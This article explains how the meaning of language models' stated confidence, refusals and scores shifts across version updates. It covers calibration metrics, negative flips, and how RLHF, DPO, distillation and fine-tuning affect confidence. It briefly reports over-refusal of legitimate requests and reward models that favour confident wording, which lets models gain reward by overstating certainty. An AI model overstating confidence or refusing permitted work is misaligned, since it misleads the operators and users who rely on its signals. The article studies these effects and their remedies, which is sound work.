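# Keeping the meaning of model confidence and refusals stable across model updates

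## What a confidence statement, refusal or warning means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Much of its output also helps readers judge how far to trust an answer or how dangerous a request might be. This output may be a phrase such as "90% sure", a refusal, a warning, or a risk score that another program reads. Any output that people or software use in this way is a signal. People learn from experience how far to rely on a model's signals, and engineers write software rules based on that experience. For example, a program may accept an answer if the stated confidence is at least 90%, or send a case to a human if the risk score is above 7. When the developer releases a new version, the words and number format stay the same, but answers marked "90% sure" may be correct more or less often than before.

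Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish token probabilities, stated confidence and behaviour as signals of a model's confidence. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Stated confidence is what the model writes out, such as "I am 80% sure". Behaviour covers hedging, expressions of doubt and declining to answer. These signals can disagree within one model. Its token probabilities may match its accuracy well while its stated percentages do not, or the reverse, and most users see only the text. An upgrade can also remove access to token probabilities. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as its most capable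 model, does not return them, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Software that relied on them needs a different signal before it can move to that model.

Refusals are harder to interpret because a user may see much the same sentence whatever the cause. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat a refusal as the result of an implicit estimate of how likely a request is to be harmful. When that estimate is too high, the model over-refuses, which means it declines a legitimate request, perhaps because the word "kill" appears in a harmless context. A model may also decline because it lacks the knowledge to answer, in which case the refusal is a sign of low confidence and is unrelated to harm. Or a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers, may have blocked the exchange regardless of what the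 main model would have done.

### Training, versions and names

Developers train a model in two broad phases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as a phase in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio to produce a "base model". Post-training then refines the base model for use. Its methods include supervised fine-tuning (further training on selected datasets) and reinforcement learning (rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones).

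*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses. People then rank several of its answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, developers train the language model to score well with the reward model, usually under a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. None of these steps rewards the model for being right at a consistent rate when it says "90% sure", unless a developer adds that goal.

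Developers repeat this procedure in production and keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models. A signal can shift with any of these revisions or at any stage of a single pass, and a pass can have many stages. Amazon's open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) starts with supervised fine-tuning, continues through six stages for reasoning, coding, instruction-following and three kinds of agent work, and ends with RLHF.

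Customers select the finished model by name. Some names refer to a snapshot, a fixed version that lets customers keep "performance and behavior" consistent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version. OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` points to the model currently in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it in June, August and October 2026. Google changes the model behind its "latest" aliases with every new release and promises two weeks' notice by email for breaking changes.

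Aliases and snapshots can be hard to tell apart by name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot. A specific version name also doesn't always guarantee a specific model. In its documentation, Google promises only that stable models "usually don't change". Google released `gemini-3.7-flash` in August 2026, and according to its October changelog, requests for that name go automatically to `gemini-3.8-flash`, as Google (2026) announced when it deprecated the older model.

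Anthropic makes a firmer promise not to update the weights (the numbers learned in training) or the configuration behind an existing model ID. The promise does not cover the systems around the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic that picks tokens from the probabilities. Anthropic warns that changes to these systems occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. This matters a lot for refusals, because a new classifier can change which requests get through even when the model itself stays the same.

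Providers also change models openly without renaming them. In February 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, and OpenAI's *Model release notes* (2026) describe the new responses as "more measured and grounded in tone". People judge how sure an answer is partly by its tone. In September OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, kept both names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. For anyone relying on a version's signals, the version is therefore the whole system that produces the output, including weights, settings and classifiers.

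### The meaning of a signal and its stability

Let S_v stand for the signal that version v emits, and let Y be some outcome in the world that the signal is supposed to bear on. The meaning of the signal value s is then

P(Y | S_v = s),

the probability that Y holds, given that version v emitted s, on a stated population of inputs. For stated confidence, Y is "the answer is right". For a warning it might be "the danger named in the warning is real". For a refusal someone has to choose, because "the request was harmful" and "the model could not have answered correctly" are different outcomes with different probabilities.

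The definition should specify the population of inputs, because the same confidence statement can be more reliable on some inputs than on others. Suppose a version is right on 95% of its "90% sure" answers to school-level questions but only 70% of its "90% sure" answers about rare diseases. If a clinic starts sending it more questions about rare diseases, its "90% sure" answers will be right less often, even though the model hasn't changed. A fair comparison of two versions therefore has to run both on the same inputs.

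A signal is stable when P(Y | S_v = s) barely changes from version v to v+1, at least for the values of s that someone acts on. Stability can fail because the new version attaches "90% sure" to different answers. It can also fail because the model becomes more accurate but hedges as it did before, which changes how likely a hedged answer is to be correct.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if, of the answers it gives at 80%, 80% are right. This is a property of a whole set of answers, so it leaves open which of them are the wrong ones. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

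ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m, N is the total, and acc_m and conf_m are the group's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It states 90% confidence on 600 and gets 420 (70%) right, and it states 60% on the other 400 and gets 240 (60%) right. The gaps between stated confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. If the next version produces the same figures, its confidence statements are still badly calibrated, but their meaning is stable. A user who has learned to read "90%" as "about 70%" can keep doing so. If the developer instead fixes the calibration, so that answers stated at 90% are right 90% of the time, that user will underestimate the model's accuracy.

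A signal that was perfectly calibrated in every version would be stable, since 90% would always mean a 90% chance of being right. But two versions can have the same ECE and still differ in what 90% means, because ECE ignores whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If one version is right on 80% of its "90%" answers and its successor is right on all of them, both show an error of 0.10 in that group. Customers can rarely look up a model's ECE anyway. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey.

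Confidence can also be useless despite a low ECE. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% on every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the mistakes. Such confidence lacks discrimination, the ability of a signal to separate right answers from wrong ones, or harmful requests from harmless ones. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

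In practice, a model can have one of these properties without the other. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports several model families whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well but still had a high ECE. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and AUROC does not depend on scale. That is sensible for comparing methods, but AUROC can miss changes that matter to anyone with a fixed threshold. A new version can raise every confidence value without changing the order of its answers or its AUROC, and far more answers can then pass the threshold.

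An average over a whole test can also hide a confidence method's weakness on questions where the model's knowledge has changed, because most questions come out the same way before and after a change to the model. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated out the questions that one checkpoint, a saved state of a model partway through training, answered correctly and another got wrong. One method it tested takes the model's probability of producing an answer as its confidence in that answer. Applied to the open model Marin 8B on *Jeopardy!* questions, this method reached an AUROC of 0.886 on the full test, close to the 0.890 of an estimator trained directly on the later checkpoints. On the questions whose result had changed, the method scored 0.760 and the estimator 0.825. The size of this gap may not carry over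 to released products, because the study used pre-training checkpoints.

### A threshold that lets more errors through

A threshold is a signal value at which someone acts differently. For example, a system might accept any answer stated with at least 90% confidence and send the rest to a human for review. In the invented figures below, both model versions answer the same 1,000 questions.

| | Old version | New version |
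|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 850 |
| Answers at 90% or more, accepted without review | 400 | 850 |
| Right answers among those accepted | 380 | 765 |
| Errors accepted without review | 20 | 85 |
| Answers sent to a human | 600 | 150 |

Accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, but the number of unreviewed errors more than quadrupled. The system now accepts a little over twice as many answers without review, and the error rate among those answers has doubled from 5% to 10%. Either change alone would have roughly doubled the unreviewed errors, and their effects multiply.

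This can happen even if the new version is not overconfident. Suppose every accepted answer carried a stated confidence of exactly 90%. The old version was then underconfident, because 95% of those answers were right. The new version is right on 765 of 850, exactly 90%, so a calibration test on that group would show an improvement. But the operator learned from the old version to expect one accepted answer in twenty to be wrong, and now one in ten is. Nobody chose this trade-off, though the operator may still like it because the reviewers' load has fallen from 600 cases to 150.

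### Negative flips

Users also learn which questions a model gets right. A negative flip is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues introduced the measure for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). Their example is an improved version of photo software that makes mistakes on old pictures the previous version sorted correctly. They trained the same network twice on the same data, changing only the random starting values. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy is right on half of those images, replacing one with the other causes negative flips on 5.2% of the test images without improving accuracy.

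Language models can also fail after an update on questions they previously answered correctly. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) give the example of a question about the loudest animal on Earth, to which Qwen2.5 correctly answered the blue whale and Qwen3 answered the howler monkey. On HumanEval, a small set of programming tasks, they counted 10 to 17 such failures, called negative flips, in each of five updates, out of 43 to 125 tasks that the old version had solved.

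Published negative flip rates are not always directly comparable, because their denominators differ. Yan and colleagues divide by all inputs, while Sheng and Lu divide only by the inputs the old version got right. If the threshold example included 60 negative flips, the rate would be 6% by the first method and 7.5% by the second.

Negative flips and changes in the meaning of confidence can occur independently. If the new version gets a question wrong that the old version got right, but states 50% instead of 95%, the meaning of its confidence may be intact. The 85 unreviewed errors could also arise without any negative flips. The new version might keep all 800 right answers, correct 50 old mistakes, and repeat the other 150 while stating 90% or more on 85 of them. The old version made those mistakes too, but it stated lower confidence on most of them, so a human reviewed those.

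### Origin, order and resolution

When a model's signal is a score, the score can change in three basic ways. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe them with a simple model, which they developed for language models that grade research proposals (their experiments belong with the later discussion of ratings). Version v gives item x the score

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v·z(x) + b_v).

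The vector z(x) holds assessments of the item on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w_v set how much each criterion counts, b_v is an offset, and g_v is an increasing function that turns the total into the reported score.

Suppose there are two criteria. Proposal A gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, B gets 4 and 8, and C gets 6 and 7. The old version weights soundness at 0.6 and novelty at 0.4, adds no offset, and reports the total unchanged. A and C both total 6.4, and B totals 5.6. With a threshold of 6, A and C pass.

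If only b changes, the origin of the scale shifts. For example, if the offset b drops by one point, A and C score 5.4 and B scores 4.6, so nothing passes. The ranking stays the same, and lowering the threshold to 5 restores every decision.

If w changes, the order changes. Suppose the weights swap, so that novelty counts for 0.6. A's score falls to 5.6, B's rises to 6.4 and C's rises to 6.6, so B now passes and A fails. No table that converts old scores to new ones can reproduce this, because A and C had the same old score but now have different ones.

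If g flattens, the score loses resolution. For example, the new version might compress its totals so much that A and C come out at 7.04 and B at 6.96. Rounded to whole numbers, all three are 7. The underlying assessments may be as good as before, but the reported score no longer distinguishes B from A and C.

Recalibration means applying a function that converts scores from one scale to another. It repairs a change of origin. Zhang and Yang prove a somewhat more general result: whenever the new weights are a positive multiple c of the old ones, a single increasing function h turns old scores into new ones,

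h(s) = g_new(c·(g_old⁻¹(s) − b_old) + b_new).

The function undoes the old reporting scale, removes the old offset, rescales, and then applies the new offset and reporting scale. If the weights are not proportional and the items are varied enough, some pairs of items must swap order, which no order-preserving function can reverse. Zhang and Yang propose scoring the items again with the new version if the order has changed, and withholding the new version if resolution has been lost.

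After a change in how proposals are ranked, an operator with enough labelled cases can recalibrate the scores by estimating again how often each new score goes with a good proposal. This makes the meaning of the scores correct again, but it does not restore the old selection of proposals, and the new ranking may separate good from bad less well. For example, if a model gives every proposal a 7, the operator can correctly match that score to the average probability that a proposal is good, but the score does not help anyone choose between proposals.

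The model is an idealisation. Nobody observes z(x) directly, real scoring may not be a weighted sum, and a new version may assess an item differently before any weighting. The model fits stated confidence even less well, because a new version may also change the answer being scored. Still, the distinction matters for the threshold example. If the new version's right answers mostly sit at 97% and its errors at 91%, a higher threshold will catch most of those errors. But if all 850 accepted answers carry the same "90%", no threshold can separate the 765 right ones from the 85 wrong ones.

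## How post-training changes stated confidence

Pre-training often gives a model token probabilities that match its accuracy, although nobody trains it to be calibrated. This follows from how pre-training scores predictions. At each step the model incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose "yes" follows a certain kind of question 70% of the time and "no" follows it the other 30%. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p, its average penalty is

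L(p) = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

The average penalty is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61 (using natural logarithms). At p = 0.99 it rises to 1.39, because each "no" adds a large penalty. Statisticians call a scoring method a proper scoring rule if reporting the true frequency gives the best average score.

The same answer can be worded in many ways, so calibrated tokens do not guarantee calibrated answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and asked when a base model is calibrated across these groups. Their theory predicts calibration if the model can easily learn, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed across the groups. Base models should meet this condition when they answer directly, without first writing out their reasoning. In the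 experiments, these models were well calibrated when they did so, even those with a billion weights or fewer.

These probabilities reflect the training text, so a mistake most writers repeat can still get a high probability. Stated confidence has a weaker basis, because pre-training teaches a model when people write "I'm 90% sure", and people who write that are right at widely varying rates. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured both signals in six open base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The ECE ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 for token probabilities and from 0.17 to 0.52 for stated percentages.

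### When training rewards the best answer

Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers concentrates a model's probability on one answer. If "yes" has a 70% chance of being right, a model that says "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time is right in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, while a model that always says "yes" is right in 70%. Training therefore pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1, although the evidence for "yes" is no stronger than before. The probability that the model says "yes" then no longer estimates the probability that "yes" is right.

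Supervised fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pre-training, so it need not have this effect. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) also found that plain DPO gave the worst calibration of the four methods they compared. They attribute this to "preference collapse", in which the model concentrates on preferred answers and neglects alternatives that may be right.

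When a model gives many answers a probability of exactly 1.0, the probabilities can't distinguish those answers from one another. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini returned a probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%.

Much of the remaining damage is to the scale of the confidence scores, and a base model can help correct it. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used base models as a reference for adjusting the confidence of post-trained models, without labelled answers. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the expected calibration error (ECE) on medical exam questions fell from 25.2% to 5.4%. With the small open model Gemma-3-12B as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

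### The GPT-4 curves and two later comparisons

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy on MMLU questions before and after post-training. The curve is close to perfect calibration before post-training and further from it afterwards. The plots use the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the answer letters, so they do not show how post-training affected confidence that GPT-4 stated as a percentage. They also cover only one model and are more than three years old.

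A decline in calibration between the stages of one model's training is weak evidence of how calibration will change from one release to the next. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. A customer who had learned from GPT-3.5 to treat 0.96 as little better than a coin toss would have badly misread GPT-4, even though its calibration had improved.

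Stated confidence has shifted by similar amounts. Scale asked several OpenAI models to give a confidence score with each answer on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test the company helped create. The December 2024 version of o1 stated 93% confidence on average and got 8.0% of the answers right. Its successor o3, at its high reasoning setting, stated 55% and got 20.3% right. Both were far too confident, but a correction learned on o1 would have lowered o3's stated confidence far too much. We can't tell from these results which part of o3's training lowered its confidence.

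### Reward models that favour confident wording

RLHF can also directly affect the confidence score a model writes. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this by attaching confidence scores to answers in RewardBench, a set of paired answers in which one is known to be better. They drew high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. In some pairs, the two answers were identical except for the score. The table shows the results for ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO, a DPO-trained model that can also be used as one.

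| What the model had to choose between | Choice counted | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better and worse answer, no scores | Better answer | 92% | 75% |
| Two copies of the better answer | High confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Two copies of the worse answer | High confidence | 87% | 59% |
| Better answer with low confidence, worse answer with high | Better answer | 41% | 64% |

ArmoRM scored the more confident copy higher in 2,884 of the 2,973 pairs made from better answers. It did the same for most worse answers, where a useful reward model would score the less confident copy higher. When the worse answer had high stated confidence and the better answer had low stated confidence, ArmoRM scored the worse answer higher more often than not. Tulu-2-DPO showed a milder version of the same bias.

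A language model trained against such a reward could get more reward by stating high confidence regardless of what it knows. Leng and colleagues compared public models before and after preference training and found that stated confidence clustered at the top of the scale afterward. They also report that PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, made calibration worse in their own training runs, but their figures only partly support this. On Llama3-8B, ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons. On Mistral-7B, it rose in eight of twelve, by less than two percentage points each time.

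An overconfident model's ECE can fall even as its stated confidence rises, if its accuracy rises more. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% with PPO when it reasoned step by step, and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence is the sum of its accuracy and ECE, which rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%.

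Another run better isolates the reward model's effect. The ordinary PPO training prompts did not request a confidence score, so the reward model's bias had little chance to affect stated confidence. Leng and colleagues added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the biased reward model. ECE was higher than with ordinary PPO in nine of the twelve Llama tests. When Llama answered directly, the AUROC of its stated confidence was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six datasets, so the score was almost useless for spotting mistakes. Mistral's ECE rose in only six of twelve tests, so the harm varies with the model.

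Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. The first retrains the reward model on answers with confidence scores attached, so that it prefers high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward r̂ for the text alone, and computes

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5),

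where Δ is a running average of recent rewards and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer's reward is one point above average. Stating 90% then adds 0.8 to it. If the reward is one point below average, stating 90% subtracts 0.8 and stating 10% adds 0.8.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the second remedy cut the Llama model's ECE from 0.17 to 0.05 when it answered directly, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. AUROC barely changed, from 0.582 to 0.584. The remedy mostly corrected the overall level of stated confidence, which was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Neither remedy checks answers against facts, so a persuasive wrong answer with an above-average reward still gets more reward if the model states high confidence.

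### Rewards for right answers and nothing else

Developers can train without human preferences on tasks where a program can check the answer. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has probability q of being right, its expected reward is q whatever confidence it states, so a wrong answer given with 99% confidence is penalized no more than one given with 51%. Admitting ignorance also gets 0. Most benchmarks score it the same way, which makes a blind guess the better strategy, a point that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take from Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

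In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared reinforcement learning using this reward with supervised fine-tuning on three sizes of the open model Qwen3. They used 500 training examples for each task and took the probability of the final decision token as the model's confidence. For the 8-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8% but lowered ECE only from 16.8% to 14.8%. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy less, to 81.3%, but cut ECE to 6.0%. They attribute most of the small drop in ECE under reinforcement learning to the extra correct answers, because nearly all the confidence values stayed close to 1.

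To find the reason, they sampled 64 responses to each question from the untrained models, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already sometimes produces. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of these responses gave the decision token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right, so there were almost no cautious responses to reward. They explain that the model has usually chosen an answer in its written reasoning before it reaches the decision. The last token copies that answer, and its probability measures how reliably the model copies.

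### Distillation from a model that knows more

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answers itself, and the teacher supplies a target probability for every token. The teacher is often larger, but it can also be a copy of the student with extra help, such as the correct solution.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving the teacher extra information causes a problem for the student's stated confidence. Suppose a teacher that can see the solution is right 95% of the time, and a student that can't is right 60% of the time. The teacher has good reason to write "Confidence: 0.95", but the student learns to write the same thing even though it will have to work without the solution. Zhang and colleagues prove that the student cannot recover the teacher's chance of success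 from the question alone, and that the teacher's confidence is too high a target on average whenever the extra information helps.

Their measurements support the claim that confidence rises better than the claim that overconfidence gets worse. In all eight comparisons, average confidence rose but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, one method raised average confidence from 89.7% to 97.2% and accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%, which narrowed the gap from 58.7 to 48.1 points. The loss of resolution, meaning that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well, can be more serious. On tool-use tasks, a right answer from the original Qwen3-8B had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in 40% of pairs, but this fell to 8.5% after distillation because most of the scores were tied near the maximum. For Olmo-3-7B, the same figure rose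 from 35% to 50%.

Ordinary on-policy distillation is also slow to correct a student that is confidently wrong. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* that the ordinary method's updates become weak when the student already gives a token a high probability, even if the teacher disagrees. Their alternative directly compares the two models' probabilities for that token, which restores much of the correction.

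### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and confidence can mean different things at different points in it. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of maths problems. They trained one by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a 32-billion-weight model, one by reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, and one by on-policy distillation from that larger model. They measured confidence by how sharply the token probabilities concentrated on a few candidates, so the results concern an internal score, not percentages the model writes.

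Li and colleagues tested whether the score predicted, before any reasoning, which problems the model would solve. During reasoning, they used it to stop low-confidence attempts early and save computation. Afterwards, they took a majority vote over many attempts, counting either all of them or only the most confident 10%.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | AIME 2024 accuracy, full budget → 30% of budget | Vote of all attempts | Vote of most confident 10% |
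|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | not compared | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 18.8% → 26.9% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 21.6% → 22.9% | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 20.8% → 26.5% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

AIME is a maths competition, and the other columns average over four sets of maths problems. An AUROC of 0.320 is well below chance, which means that before it started reasoning, the reinforcement-learning version was more confident on problems it went on to fail than on those it went on to solve. Its confidence over completed attempts was still the best guide to which attempts to count. The distilled version's early confidence was informative, but later in the reasoning it became more confident in wrong attempts than in right ones.

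A routing system that sends apparently hard problems to a larger model could therefore start choosing wrongly after an update from the distilled version to the reinforcement-learning one. Recalibrating with an order-preserving function would not help, because the ranking has reversed. The competition sets are small, but the reversal also appears on the 500 problems of MATH500, where the AUROC was 0.255. The study covers only mathematics and one 7-billion-parameter model, so other models may not show the same division between the three training methods.

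### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

Post-training usually introduces a chat format, with separate turns for the user and the assistant, so a before-and-after comparison can mix the effects of the format and the training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated these effects by testing each instruction-tuned model with and without its chat format. Instruction tuning raised accuracy on MMLU by 3.7 percentage points on average and raised the ECE of the token probabilities by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE. The total increase in ECE varied widely between models. It roughly doubled in Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.06 to 0.11, and rose from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B.

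Next, they asked how sure the models were of a given answer, changing only whose turn the answer appeared in. They tested every answer option in both places, so the answer in the assistant's turn was not necessarily one the model had chosen. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 18 percentage points for stated percentages and 27 points for phrases such as "very high". The ECE of the stated percentages was also 18 points worse. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, stated percentages were 11 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

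The effect is the opposite of what sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would produce. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as evidence that it had grounds for giving it. They advise putting the model's answer in the user's turn when asking for a confidence score. This needs no retraining and also improved calibration on maths problems and open-ended questions. Some overconfidence remained. Confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%, but even with the answers in the user's turn, the totals averaged between about 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers asked. The change also puts the scores on a new scale, so operators who make it need to check any threshold they set using the old prompt.

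### Why studies reach different verdicts

Post-training does not worsen calibration in every comparison. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of several open models on five kinds of task. ECE fell after tuning in some cases, including Llama-3-8B on humanities questions. They then used a stricter measure that includes the confidence for every answer option, and extracted that confidence in three ways. One extraction method still showed improvements of 1% to 6% for two models. With another, which reads the probability of the option's letter, calibration worsened for every model on every task. They trust this result most because using letters avoids overlap between similarly worded options.

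Studies disagree even about a single model family, Qwen3. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base versions, across model sizes and with all three confidence methods tested. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the reverse. In the 4-billion-weight model, the ECE of the token probabilities rose from 0.04 to 0.24 after post-training, and stated percentages also became worse. Their procedure may explain part of the difference, because the model rates three wrong options for every right one, which exposes any general tendency to say "confident". Calibration may differ for a user who sees only the model's confidence in its chosen answer.

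Kim and Kang (2026) found in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that the prompt matters just as much. They took answers from five open models on four question sets, together with the confidence each model had stated. They then measured the token probability of each answer twice, once after the bare question and once after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability. The answers, the stated confidence and the grading stayed the same.

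The average token score rose from 0.15 after the bare question to 0.73 after the original prompt. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. The token score therefore looks like a worse guide to errors than stated confidence with the bare question, but a better one with the original prompt. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the ECE gap between the two signals averaged 0.304 with the bare question, and changing the context moved it by 0.287. The AUROC gap was 0.145 and moved by 0.189. Switching between ways of estimating ECE moved the ECE gap by only 0.005 to 0.027.

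Most of this movement came from the instruction. When the baseline was a short-answer prompt instead of a bare question, the gap moved by 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC. Kim and Kang compared prompts, not model versions, but customers often rewrite their prompts when they move to a new model. Customers who change both at once cannot tell which one changed the confidence.

### Customers' own fine-tuning

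Customers can change a model's confidence by fine-tuning the model on their own data. Yaldiz and colleagues found encouraging results for narrow decisions with labelled examples. Supervised fine-tuning on 500 content moderation examples cut the ECE of Qwen3-4B from 24.3% to 5.3% and raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 87.5%. Calibration also improved on a second moderation dataset that was not used in training, with ECE falling from 18.2% to 8.3%.

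With longer outputs, the effect depends on the task and on how the customer computes confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well seven confidence scores identified the answers to reject over the course of supervised fine-tuning. On this measure, zero means the score is no help, and a negative value means it tends to reject the better answers. For average token probability, the measure rose from 0.09 to 0.37 on translation from English to Afrikaans and from 0.06 to 0.35 on reading comprehension, but stayed near zero on maths problems. For another score, it rose from 0.24 to 0.45 on translation but fell from 0.09 to −0.24 on reading comprehension.

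Some of these changes happened between the first pass through the training data and the end of training, so two saved versions from a single run can need different thresholds. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) identifies what the model knew before fine-tuning as a possible cause of poor calibration afterward.

### Training that rewards calibration

Developers can include calibration in the reward. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model state a confidence p after its answer and gave it a reward of

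2p − p² if the answer was right, and −p² if it was wrong.

This equals the usual 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared difference between that outcome and p. The average of such squared differences is known as the Brier score. If the model has probability q of being right, its expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The last term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so stating the true probability gives the highest average score. The remaining q² term still rewards accuracy. For a question the model gets right 60% of the time, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.20.

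On factual questions, this training cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

Whether such training lowers accuracy depends on the baseline. Guo and colleagues compared the trained model with the model they started from. Zhang and colleagues compared a similar Brier-based method, RLCR, with reinforcement learning for correctness alone. On science questions, Qwen3-8B reached 74.5% accuracy with the correctness reward and 65.8% with RLCR, while ECE was modestly lower with RLCR (0.143 versus 0.169). A model can therefore become more accurate than it was before training but remain less accurate than if it had been trained for correctness alone.

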